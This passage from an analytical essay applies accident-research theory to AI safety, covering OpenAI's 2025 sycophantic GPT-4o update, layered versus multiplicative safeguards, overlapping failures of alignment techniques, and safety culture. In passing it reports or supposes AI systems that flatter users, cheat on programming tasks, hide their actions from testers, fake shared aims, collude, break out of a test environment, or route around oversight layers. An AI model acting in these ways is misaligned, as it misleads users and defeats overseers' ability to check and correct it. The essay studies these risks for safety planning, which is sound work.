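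Perrow and Leveson study the same features of technology, but Leveson is more confident that people can manage them, as the blog post *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out. They disagree mainly about extra safeguards. For Perrow, a safeguard is one more part that can interact badly with the others. One of Leveson's own examples supports his view. NASA tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, in case one had a fault, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) follow Leveson in thinking that new controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system. A redesign that removes the hazard is better still, since it also makes the system simpler.

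The systems approach has weaknesses too. Analysts can always add another contributing factor, just as they can always trace a chain of events further back, and experts can disagree about what kind of accident a disaster was. Kroll and colleagues cite Chernobyl as an accident in which the parts worked as designed, whereas Perrow blamed large mistakes. There is also little proof that the newer methods prevent more accidents. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared them with the standard method in the chemical industry.

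### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training and review in some detail, which makes the episode a good test of both kinds of analysis.

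GPT-4o's flattery of users is easy to explain as a chain of events. OpenAI added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like to hear that they are right, so training rewarded agreeable answers and the model learned to favour them. On this analysis, the ratings are the root cause, and the remedy is to drop them or give them less weight. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

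OpenAI published the longer account three days later, with many more contributing factors than the first statement. In the blog entry *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) found the first statement "relatively thin" but compared the longer account to a good report on a computer outage.

| Stage | What contributed |
|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI combined several changes, involving user ratings, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. |
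| Automated tests | The results generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured flattery. |
| Trial with users | The small group who tried the model seemed to like it. |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery, as some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. |
| Decision to release | OpenAI gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. |
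| Use | People were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. |

Unlike the chain, the longer list shows how the model passed the review. It also reveals a weakness in the user trial that OpenAI did not spell out. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped cause the problem in training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well, so the trial could hardly have caught the fault.

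The two analyses also lead to different remedies. Changing the weight of the ratings deals with one source of flattery. OpenAI promised to test for flattery before releases, to pay more attention to testers' impressions, and to let worries about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. The last measure could also stop a fault nobody has thought of yet. It fits Kroll and colleagues' more general argument that allowing people to raise concerns is not enough unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat those concerns as decisive.

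OpenAI's account calls for some caution because the company was investigating itself and called its findings about the training an early assessment. Perrow warned about investigators with an interest in the result. He also warned that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them without looking at plants that had both conditions and no accident. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times since May 2024, apparently without ever having a test for flattery in its release process. The lack of a test could allow a flattering model to be released, but something else had to make the model flattering.

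If OpenAI had run a good test for flattery and let it block the release, that one measure would probably have stopped the update, however many causes the flattery had.

### Indirect, diffuse and multiple causes

Hendrycks and Woodside conflate several claims about causes. An indirect cause works through intermediate steps. A diffuse factor works indirectly across many cases, so nobody can trace its effect in any one of them. An outcome has multiple causes when several conditions contribute to it.

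An effect can have indirect causes or multiple causes without having both. The push that topples the first domino in a row indirectly causes the last one to fall, but it is a single cause and anyone can trace its effect. If two officers must each turn a key to launch a missile, the launch has two direct causes.

Hendrycks and Woodside used smoking as an example against demands for a short causal story. Smoking is an indirect and diffuse cause, but it is a poor example of multiple causes, because it accounts for about 80–90% of lung cancer deaths in the United States. Someone who wanted to prevent lung cancer in 1960 would have done well to concentrate on cigarettes rather than divide their effort equally among cigarettes, radon gas and air pollution.

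Another of their examples, that increasing a country's wealth reduces child mortality, is better. Nobody can say which children the wealth saved, but it pays for clean water, food, vaccines and doctors, so the fall in mortality really does have many causes.

Both examples show that something can matter a great deal even if nobody can trace its effect in a single case. That is a good reason to fund some work without a short explanation of how it prevents a catastrophe. But the examples don't show that effort should be spread across many kinds of work, and the smoking example, if anything, supports concentrating it.

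### When one remedy is enough

Kenneth Rothman gave epidemiologists a useful way to think about multiple causes. In his account, an outcome occurs when a set of conditions that are together sufficient to produce it is present. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with the lights in a house, which need bulbs, wiring, a switch in the right position, a power grid and a power source. Removing any one of these five is enough to keep the house dark.

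Disasters can work the same way. A release of poisonous gas kills thousands only if there is a lot of gas, the wind blows towards people, and those people have no warning. According to Perrow, the US government counted 17 American releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal, but the other conditions were missing. Cook, a physician, makes the general claim in his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that each small failure behind a catastrophe is necessary and only the combination is sufficient. Taken literally, this means that fixing any one of the failures would have prevented the catastrophe, so multiple causes of this kind make a particular accident easier to prevent.

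Yet Cook calls the search for root causes "fundamentally wrong" and thinks that fixes made after an accident usually achieve little, because the faults hidden in a complex system keep changing. The combination of faults that caused the accident was very unlikely to recur anyway, and the fix doesn't address other combinations. It may even make the system more complex.

Suppose that a catastrophe happens if

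(A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E).

Removing B closes one of the three routes, and removing A closes two. If A were part of every route, removing it would prevent the catastrophe altogether. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* uses the example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water causes the disease only when other factors are also present. But if contaminated water is part of every route to cholera, clean water prevents the disease entirely.

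A problem with many causes may still have a single remedy, depending on whether the causes share a condition that people can remove and whether something else would replace that condition.

Leaded petrol was such a condition, or close to it, in a large and complicated society. Refiners began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. Americans also took in lead from paint, water pipes and the solder in food cans, and the harm it did depended on their age, diet and housing. In the 1970s the US government began to force lead out of petrol, without first having to reform the culture of the oil industry. James Pirkle and colleagues reported in 1994 that the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. They thought the main reasons were the removal of lead from petrol and from soldered cans. Petrol had been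 by far the more widespread source of the two, and blood lead had fallen closely in step with the lead in petrol between 1976 and 1980.

Defenders of the 2022 essay could reply that this one measure itself had many causes. Scientists had to show that lead was building up in people, regulators needed the legal power to act, and carmakers wanted unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters. This is true, and it is a good reason to support research and institutions long before anyone knows which measure they will lead to. But the fact that one remedy had many causes does not show that safety needs many remedies.

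Leaded petrol was also an easier problem than AI, because refiners had substitutes for lead and a blood test could show whether the policy was working. Single remedies that solve a whole problem may be uncommon anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* mentions that smallpox disappeared after mass vaccination, but treats diseases with one clear and necessary cause as exceptions.

Every catastrophe caused by advanced AI requires somebody to have built the AI, so not building it would prevent them all, just as clean water prevents cholera. Perrow, the leading theorist of accidents with many small causes, similarly thought that one large decision could prevent such accidents. He wanted society to abandon, sharply scale back or completely redesign technologies that were complex, tightly coupled and capable of killing hundreds of people at once.

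The difficulty with this remedy is that if one company or country stops, another may carry on. The third premise is therefore more plausible when narrowed to the claim that nobody has found a fix that would close every route to catastrophe while people keep building more advanced AI.

### Safe models and safe systems

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has applied Leveson's ideas to AI in some detail. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla. The car was steering itself when a lorry crossed the road in front of it, and neither the car nor the driver braked. Tesla emphasised that drivers must stay alert. Federal investigators agreed that the driver had made a mistake, but also found that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and that the car could not recognise a crossing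 lorry. Dobbe concludes that the manufacturer should either make such situations detectable or restrict self-steering to places where its errors are harmless.

Three years later, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks by 96 experts. Dobbe mainly objects that the survey confuses system safety with model reliability. A reliable model can be dangerous, since more accurate face recognition is a better tool for persecuting people. A safe system can also include an unreliable model. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but pilots receive fresh measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

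Dobbe also borrows Leveson's idea of the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but little limits the complexity of software except people's ability to understand it. When something goes wrong, companies tend to add another layer of software instead of reconsidering the design. Dobbe sees general-purpose AI as the extreme case and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Like some other systems thinkers, Dobbe recommends removing the hazard, and suggests that many safety-critical uses need a simpler model or no AI at all.

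Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from past disasters that they think the AI industry has not learned. Organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong things, rush their work and suppress bad news. They assume that safe parts make a safe system, and when something goes wrong they blame the operator. The lesson about safe parts is the closest to Hendrycks and Woodside's argument. In 2024, for instance, a badly formatted update to a security program stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets, although the program existed to protect those computers. Kroll and colleagues conclude that the right measures can make AI safer but will never "solve" safety, because safety takes continual effort and repair.

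This supports the third premise well for the companies and institutions that use AI, but it is less convincing as an argument against giving priority to the models themselves. A wrong weather forecast cannot work around the pilot, whereas OpenAI agents got past the barriers around them when they broke out of a test environment in July 2026. The behaviour of a part that can work around the rest of the system matters far more than the behaviour of one that can't, such as a valve.

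### No second try

Kroll and colleagues reject the question of existential risk from AI as speculative, and think it distracts from the harm that real systems do now. They also complain that people who worry about it ignore the lessons of accident research. Hendrycks and Woodside worried about it a great deal and started from those lessons. But researchers learned those lessons from accidents that had already happened, a problem that Hendrycks and Woodside had to face and that Kroll and colleagues can mostly avoid.

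People in aviation say that checklists are written in blood. In the early nineteenth century, high-pressure steam boilers exploded often, and engineers' safety devices did not help much because nobody understood what went on inside a boiler. Leveson notes that effective procedures came only well after the middle of the century. Cook goes further, arguing that people need experience of failure to run a hazardous system without failures. A reader of the 2022 essay objected that humanity might not survive its first failure with a misaligned AI.

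Hendrycks and Woodside conceded that no trial could test which factors prevent such a catastrophe, so they relied on factors that had helped in similar settings. This is reasonable, since nobody has a better source of evidence, but it leaves the size of the benefit unknown.

Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a way to think about how much reliability is enough. If a system succeeds with probability p, it has

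k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Reliability can be measured in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. If the yearly risk is constant, each extra nine multiplies the average time before a catastrophe by ten, from 100 years at two nines to 1,000 at three. One argument is that ordinary risks become acceptable at some level of reliability, but an existential catastrophe is intolerable even once, so adding nines remains worthwhile.

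The formula does not help determine how many nines a real system has. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the yearly risk is below one in 1,000, people would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

A better reply to the objection is that people can learn from near misses. Perrow developed his theory from the accident at Three Mile Island, which did not become a catastrophe. Organisations can also rehearse failures. Kroll and colleagues describe exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why, and others in which engineers deliberately break parts of a running service to see whether it recovers. OpenAI's flattering update was a useful failure because the company could reverse it and change its procedures.

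But organisations often fail to learn from near misses. The changed catalyst had caused similar incidents without an explosion at other Shell plants before Moerdijk, yet the people at Moerdijk still believed the reaction was impossible. Some catastrophes might also come without any near misses. An AI model that behaved well until it was able to take control would give its developers very little to learn from.

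The most similar setting is probably the control of nuclear weapons, where one failure could also leave no chance to try again. Perrow reports that the political scientist Scott Sagan compared accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces with both Perrow's theory and the more hopeful one associated with La Porte, and found that Perrow's fitted better. Particular groups had often put their own interests ahead of safety, and people had drawn the wrong lessons from accidents or none at all. No accidental nuclear war has happened, but that could be due to good safeguards or to luck. Sagan later argued that redundancy, the use of backup systems, may do more harm than good, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside list a lack of redundancy as a hazardous condition.

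## How factors combine, and whether to spread effort

The value of a safeguard, such as a backup system, depends partly on how it combines with everything else. Hendrycks and Woodside's essay uses two models of this in a single paragraph, one in which AI turns out safe only if many things all go right and another in which any one of several protections is enough. The two models lead to different advice about where to put money and people.

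### When everything has to go right

In a multiplicative model, overall success is the product of several factors,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability that one requirement holds. Engineers use the same formula, which they call Lusser's law, for a chain of components that all have to work. Hendrycks and Woodside also applied the idea to individual researchers: someone with excellent taste in problems but no time to work on them achieves nothing. For AI safety, their factors included a technical solution, its cost, the safety culture of the laboratory that builds advanced AI, and the chance that somebody else builds an unsafe version.

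Suppose there are five factors, four at 0.9 and one at 0.1. Then P is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.066. Perfecting one of the strong factors raises P only to 0.073, while raising the weak one to 0.5 gives 0.33. The general rule comes from differentiating the product:

∂P/∂pᵢ = P/pᵢ.

The smaller a factor is, the more each unit of improvement in it adds to P. In this example, a small improvement in the weak factor raises P nine times as much as an equal improvement in a strong one.

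This is a good argument for looking after weak factors, but not for putting equal effort into every factor. If two factors start at 0.2 and 0.8, and there is enough money to raise them by 0.4 in total, spending it all on the weaker one gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while an even split gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. If both start at 0.5, an even split is better, but only slightly, at 0.49 compared with 0.45.

Cost matters too, since a factor may be weak because it is hard to improve. Raising a factor from 0.1 to 0.11 multiplies P by 1.1, and so does raising one from 0.9 to 0.99. A funder should therefore compare the percentage gain in each factor for the same money.

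Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that a field which works only on "the most important" factor is essentially setting all the others to zero. If so, P would also be zero, and the case for spreading effort would be overwhelming. But a factor that safety researchers ignore rarely falls to zero, because other people have their own reasons to work on it. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that companies would pay for RLHF even if they cared nothing about catastrophes, because it makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult people. In the example where both factors start at 0.5, ignoring one of them lowers P by 0.04 rather than to zero. The warning applies best to work that nobody else has a reason to do, such as preparing for failures that have not yet cost any company money.

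P also depends on how finely someone divides the problem. Ten factors at 0.8 multiply to about 0.11, so anyone can make success look unlikely by listing more requirements. The simple product also assumes that the factors are independent, but a company with a good safety culture is more likely to adopt a safe method, so these two are probably correlated. If two requirements each hold half the time, both hold 25% of the time when they are independent and 50% of the time when they always go together.

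### When one layer is enough

Defence in depth means having several protective layers, any one of which may stop a failure that the others miss. If layer i stops a failure with probability qᵢ, and the layers work independently, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

S = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

With the same five numbers as before, four at 0.9 and one at 0.1, S is 0.99991. Removing the weakest layer lowers it only to 0.9999. The factor that sharply reduced the product hardly matters here, because the other layers can substitute for it.

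The advice about where to improve also changes, because the same gain in percentage points does more good in the layer that is already better. If one layer stops 90% of failures and another stops 50%, then 5% get past both. Raising the weaker layer to 55% cuts this to 4.5%, but raising the stronger one to 95% cuts it to 2.5%. Those five points may well take more effort to gain in the stronger layer, though.

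Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, allow for this by comparing relative changes. They divide humanity's protection into prevention, response and resilience. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then kills everyone or prevents a long-term recovery. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier failures, this formula is exact even if the layers are not independent. Halving any of the three halves p, so they recommend asking which one people can halve most often.

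Sometimes it is best to spend nothing on a layer. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production.

They recommend spending on all three layers when each has a decent chance of working, because returns diminish. Suppose the first halving of c costs $1 million, the second $2 million and the third $4 million, while the first halving of e costs $3 million. Someone with $3 million should spend it all on halving c twice, while someone with $6 million can also afford to halve e. They think defending in depth tends to be the best plan only when the total budget is relatively large.

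Hendrycks and Woodside's list includes both requirements and substitutes. A safe method that no company adopts is useless however well it works, so its effectiveness and its adoption multiply. Monitoring a model and restricting its access to the internet can partly substitute for each other, so they work more like layers. A realistic model would multiply groups of factors, with layers inside some of the groups.

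For example, suppose two technical protections each work 70% of the time, independently, so at least one works 91% of the time. If companies have a 50% chance of adopting them, the overall chance of success is about 46%. Adding a third protection of the same quality raises this to 49%, while raising the chance of adoption to 70% instead gives 64%. Before using the essay's argument to choose a project, a funder has to decide whether the project supplies a missing requirement or adds another layer of protection, and Hendrycks and Woodside offered no way to tell.

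### Layers that fail together

In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all fail under exactly the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time.

Even a small overlap in what defeats the techniques greatly raises the chance that they all fail together. If there is a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten, the chance that all ten fail is at least 1%, a hundred million times what it would be if they failed independently. An eleventh technique would then add almost no protection unless it could withstand that condition.

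To see how much real techniques overlap, Dung and Mai compared seven of them against seven conditions that might make a technique fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for the technique or accept a less capable model.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share people's aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Something produces emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code did.
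- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People compare a model's answers | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another model judges the answers by written rules | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
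| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals to pursue | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among AI helpers, and training turns the result into a stronger model | 2 |

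RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A company that used all three would therefore get much less protection than it would from three methods with different weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because the only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. However, Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate.

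Dung and Mai reached these counts by argument rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. The count for iterated amplification looks generous, since they also mention that its AI helpers might deceive people or collude. Two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail at the same time, because each condition creates only a non-negligible chance of failure.

Their practical conclusion holds up better than the individual entries. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, and a developer can add one of two others. Safeguard X fails 5% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the existing one has failed. Safeguard Y fails 20% of the time whether or not the existing one has failed. Adding X leaves a 4% chance that both safeguards fail, and adding Y leaves a 2% chance. Y is the better choice, even though it fails more often overall, because it is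 less likely to fail when the existing safeguard does.

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that AI safety needs "a portfolio of different things", each meant to increase confidence in a system. This is sensible as long as they fail in different ways.

A capable AI model could also make layers fail together by looking for a way past all of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly argue that any intelligent agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans for survival and respond to them. The assumption that layers fail independently is therefore least reliable for the kind of AI that most worries Hendrycks and Woodside.

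### The case for diversification

Whether to spread research over several directions is a separate question from whether to stack safeguards on one system. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field should diversify because nobody knows what the first very advanced AI will look like, when it will arrive, or which problems will be worst. In a diverse field, researchers can start work before settling these questions, with some preparing for sudden progress and others for gradual progress.

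They did not ask individuals to diversify. A person has time to become very good at only one or two things, and is usually right to pick the most promising. The problem arises when everyone relies on the same source to judge what is most promising. If a hundred researchers each judge independently and have a 60% chance of preferring direction A to direction B, about 40 of them will work on B without any central plan. If they all follow one respected leader who prefers A, nobody will work on B.

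There is some evidence of such deference. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four complained that people in AI safety did not think for themselves enough, and some of them worried that many took their views from a few leaders. But the sample was not representative, and McLean also found the field more split on important questions than an outsider might expect.

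Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that the effort needed to fix a problem often grows faster than the time it has been neglected. If the effort is the square of the number of years, fixing a problem once after ten years takes 100 units, while dealing with it every year takes 10 in total. They gave no measurements, and some problems get easier with time. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers McLean interviewed, defended the highly theoretical safety work of earlier years by saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Good experiments became much easier once such models existed.

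Hendrycks and Woodside suggested a few big bets alongside many small ones. Diversifying does not require funding every idea, and they warned that some popular ones may do nothing to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, whatever their supporters claim.

### Why investors are a poor comparison

Hendrycks and Woodside supported their advice with an analogy to finance, where investors avoid putting all their money into the option with the highest expected return. An interpretability researcher commented on the essay that the analogy was mistaken. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return in exchange for less variance. In AI safety the aim is to minimize the probability of a catastrophe, and variance in research results probably doesn't matter.

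The commenter is right about this. A project with a 50% chance of lowering the risk of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, and otherwise no effect, lowers the overall probability by five points, so it is worth the same as a project certain to lower it by five. Someone trying to prevent a single catastrophe therefore has no reason to prefer the certain project, as an investor would.

Diversification is therefore better only if it has the higher expected value, which depends on how the benefit grows as more people join a direction. Suppose there are 100 researchers, a 60% chance that direction A is the relevant one, and a 40% chance that it is B. If n people have worked on the relevant direction, they lower the risk by √n percentage points, so each new person adds less than the last. The right-hand column below changes one assumption, so that a direction achieves nothing unless at least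 60 people work on it.

| Researchers on A and B | Expected reduction, diminishing returns | Expected reduction, at least 60 people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 69 and 31 | 7.2 points | 5.0 points |
| 50 and 50 | 7.1 points | 0 |

With diminishing returns, the best split is about 69 to 31. With the minimum of 60, spreading people out is a mistake, and an even split wastes everyone's work. The commenter thought something like this minimum was plausible because researchers find it very hard to work in a field of one, so the first few newcomers may each add more than the one before, and because alignment research might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. A field of 200 could give both directions enough people, so a field has more reason to diversify as it grows, much as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues found for budgets.

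The table also leaves out what people learn along the way. If ten of the 100 researchers could find out which direction matters early enough for the others to switch, the other 90 could all work on it and lower the risk by about 9.5 points. A test that gives its result only when dangerous AI arrives would be too late for this. The value of learning early was the main reason the commenter, despite the objection, probably agreed that a diverse portfolio was good.

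People also have different talents, which is another reason to diversify. The commenter was far more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. If researchers differ in this way, having each do the work that suits them will produce a varied field, even if one direction looks best on average.

Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that the field can diversify as long as the answers to its big questions are not highly negatively correlated, but this condition seems backwards. In the example, exactly one of A and B matters, which is the strongest possible negative correlation, and that is why having people work on both is useful. Perhaps they meant that work suited to one future might do harm in another, which would be a good reason for caution.

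### The bet on reinforcement learning

Hendrycks and Woodside's own example of badly spread effort was AI safety research. Until shortly before 2022, they wrote, safety researchers had spent a very large share of their effort on reinforcement learning, or training by reward. They called this allocation "obviously suboptimal". Some safety researchers had even advised colleagues who worked on deep learning to use reinforcement-learning tasks, because the method was "strictly more general". Most reinforcement learning already used neural networks by then, so "deep learning" here means training networks on fixed collections of text, images or other examples. Most of the wider field was working on this kind of training, which also produced language models.

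In 2022 this was easy to believe. Many people had expected general AI to grow out of systems like AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. OpenAI had at first focused almost entirely on reinforcement learning, then moved heavily towards language models. Jamie Bernardi, another of McLean's interviewees, said that the old picture of an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles did not seem to be coming true, and that current systems were powerful because of enormous amounts of training data.

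In September 2024, a little over two years after the essay, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from an ordinary language model, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it mainly for getting them right, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Other leading developers adopted the approach, and reinforcement learning became central to the most capable models.

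This does not show that the earlier researchers were right. Many of them expected agents that learned almost everything by trial and error in simulated worlds, whereas o1 first learned from a large amount of human writing. A safety method designed for an agent in a simple game may not work on a language model. Hendrycks and Woodside had also argued that the problems specific to reinforcement learning were much less tractable at the time. The later success of reinforcement learning does not refute that, so working on those problems may still have been a poor bet when researchers made it.

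But the heavy investment produced more than their complaint suggests, including RLHF. Reinforcement learning researchers had also studied reward hacking for years before language-model agents began to cheat on programming tasks. If everyone had followed the 2022 ranking and left the area, fewer people in the field would have understood the method when it returned.

Both rankings treated the two approaches as rivals, but the most capable systems turned out to combine them. Daniel Filan nearly anticipated this in his interview with McLean, several months before o1, when he noted that AlphaGo and language models both put reinforcement learning on top of learning from examples. He warned that people who expected language models to lead to general AI might be repeating the mistake they had made about AlphaGo, and he expected general AI to differ from language models about as much as language models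 differed from AlphaGo. His warning against overconfidence was a good one, although so far the leading systems are still built on language models.

The best way to divide effort depends heavily on how confident people are in their ranking. In the example with diminishing returns, someone 60% sure of direction A should put about 69 of the 100 researchers on it. Someone 90% sure should put 99 there, and would gain almost nothing from the last researcher on B. The history of reinforcement learning is a reason to distrust claims of 90% confidence.

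## Incentives, rules and safety culture

Hendrycks and Woodside wanted to spread effort across a range of factors, many of which have little to do with algorithms. Three of the fourteen conditions on their list concern technical safeguards: layered defences, redundancy, and fail-safes, which let a system fail gracefully. The other eleven concern pressure, money, rules and habits. A hypothetical case can show how these work. A company plans to release a new model on Friday, but on the Tuesday before, a tester reports that the model concealed some of its actions in a few runs.

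| Group | Factor | How it could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Pressures | Productivity | Managers treat Friday as fixed and the report as an obstacle |
| | Competition | A rival's launch on Monday makes a week's delay look expensive |
| | Incentives inside the company | Staff earn bonuses for shipping on time, and the tester fears punishment for speaking up |
| | Social pressure | The public or powerful people push for caution, or for speed |
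| Resources | Budget and computing power | The safety team cannot afford to repeat the tests |
| | Size of the safety team | Nobody has time to read the logs |
| | Cost of the safety measure | The known fix makes the model slower, so managers do without it |
| Rules | Company policy and law | A report like this one stops the release until somebody explains it |
| Culture | Alarm fatigue | The last ten reports were false alarms, so nobody reads this one |
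| | Less inspection | After several trouble-free releases, the company checks new models less closely |
| | Safety culture | Colleagues thank the tester, or roll their eyes |

Each of these factors affects whether the company releases the model despite its concealment, though none of them caused the model to conceal anything. The factors also depend on one another. A rule that halts a release when testers report a problem has no effect if they are afraid to report one, and a larger safety team is of little use if the release date cannot move.

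More caution in one place can cause trouble in another. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is then real, and people may start to ignore alarms after so many false ones.

### Safety culture and its five habits

Hendrycks and Woodside gave more space to safety culture, the general attitude towards safety within an organisation or field, than to any other factor on the list. They quoted Leveson's view that it is the most important one to fix. In 2022 they thought machine learning had a poor safety culture, because many researchers rolled their eyes when anyone mentioned safety. They did not expect lectures to help, and thought researchers would need interesting, well-defined safety problems and the money to work on them before safety could become a norm of the whole community.

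For organisations, they listed five habits that researchers had found in high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents:

- **Preoccupation with failure.** People look for failures that nobody has seen yet, including very rare ones.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** They distrust tidy explanations. OpenAI's first statement on its flattering model, which blamed short-term feedback, was the kind of explanation they would question.
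- **Sensitivity to operations.** They watch the running system closely for unexpected behaviour.
- **Commitment to resilience.** When something surprises them, they adapt quickly and try new ideas.
- **Loosely specified structure.** News can reach anyone who needs it, without going up a fixed chain of command first.

In the example, a company with these habits would want to know why the model concealed its actions, and the tester could take the report straight to whoever decides on the release. But researchers found the habits by studying only organisations with good records, so the studies can't show whether less reliable organisations have them too.

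### Does culture predict accidents?

The best comparisons come from ordinary workplaces, where researchers mostly study *safety climate*, which is easier to measure than culture. Safety climate is how workers perceive an organisation's safety policies and practices, such as whether managers take safety seriously. Researchers usually use questionnaires to measure it.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many studies of safety climate. Among 421 groups, some work teams and some whole organisations, a better climate went with fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of −0.39 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). Among 27,639 individuals, each person's own view of the climate correlated with accidents at only −0.14. Squaring these correlations shows that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation among groups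 and 2% among individuals.

The result for groups is fairly impressive, since accidents are rare and partly a matter of luck. It also does not seem to come from workers' general tendency to report things negatively, because the correlation was stronger when accident data came from official records (−0.42) than from workers' own reports (−0.21), although only two samples used the latter. Groups under more work pressure had more accidents, with a correlation of 0.33. This supports another item on the 2022 list, but it is based on just three samples.

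A correlation between safety climate and injuries does not show which came first. Someone who has just seen a colleague injured will probably rate the company's safety lower on the next questionnaire. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries after measuring the climate from studies that counted them before. Climate correlated with later injuries at −0.24, and earlier injuries correlated with climate at −0.29. Both estimates rest on about ten small samples, and their margins of error overlap, so there is little reason to think one effect is larger than the other.

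The two effects may well form a feedback loop, in which a poor climate leads to accidents and accidents make the climate worse. Beus and colleagues also found that climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, which gives less reason to hope that a good culture today will protect a company from a disaster ten years from now. A US government audit suggested that workers fail to report up to two thirds of injuries, partly because they fear punishment or the loss of a bonus, so a company with a bad culture can look safe in its injury records.

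Someone choosing what to fund needs to know whether changing the safety climate prevents accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of attempts to make workplaces safer. Engineering controls, such as guards on machines, worked best, especially when nobody had to decide to use them. Programmes to improve the safety climate had modest short-term effects, and the evidence for them was limited. Safety training did not work without other measures.

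Laws and inspections had small effects, but they reach many people. In 2015 about 2.9% of workers in the European Union had an accident at work. At that rate, a law that cuts accidents by 1% among ten million workers would prevent about 2,900 accidents a year. A programme that halves accidents at a plant with 1,000 workers would prevent about 15.

These studies support including culture on Hendrycks and Woodside's list, but not putting it first. Dyreborg and colleagues found that removing the hazard helped more, which Leveson also recommends where possible. Cuts and falls at work are also very different from the release of an advanced AI model. Workplace accidents are common enough to count, and they usually hurt the people who take the risk, whereas an AI company's mistakes may mostly hurt other people.

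### Culture as an explanation after the fact

In *The use and abuse of culture*, a talk to safety professionals, the sociologist Hopkins (2018) compared the term "safety culture" to a fog that descends on a conversation until meaning disappears. Hopkins prefers to define culture as "the way we do things around here" because practices are easier to observe and change than values.

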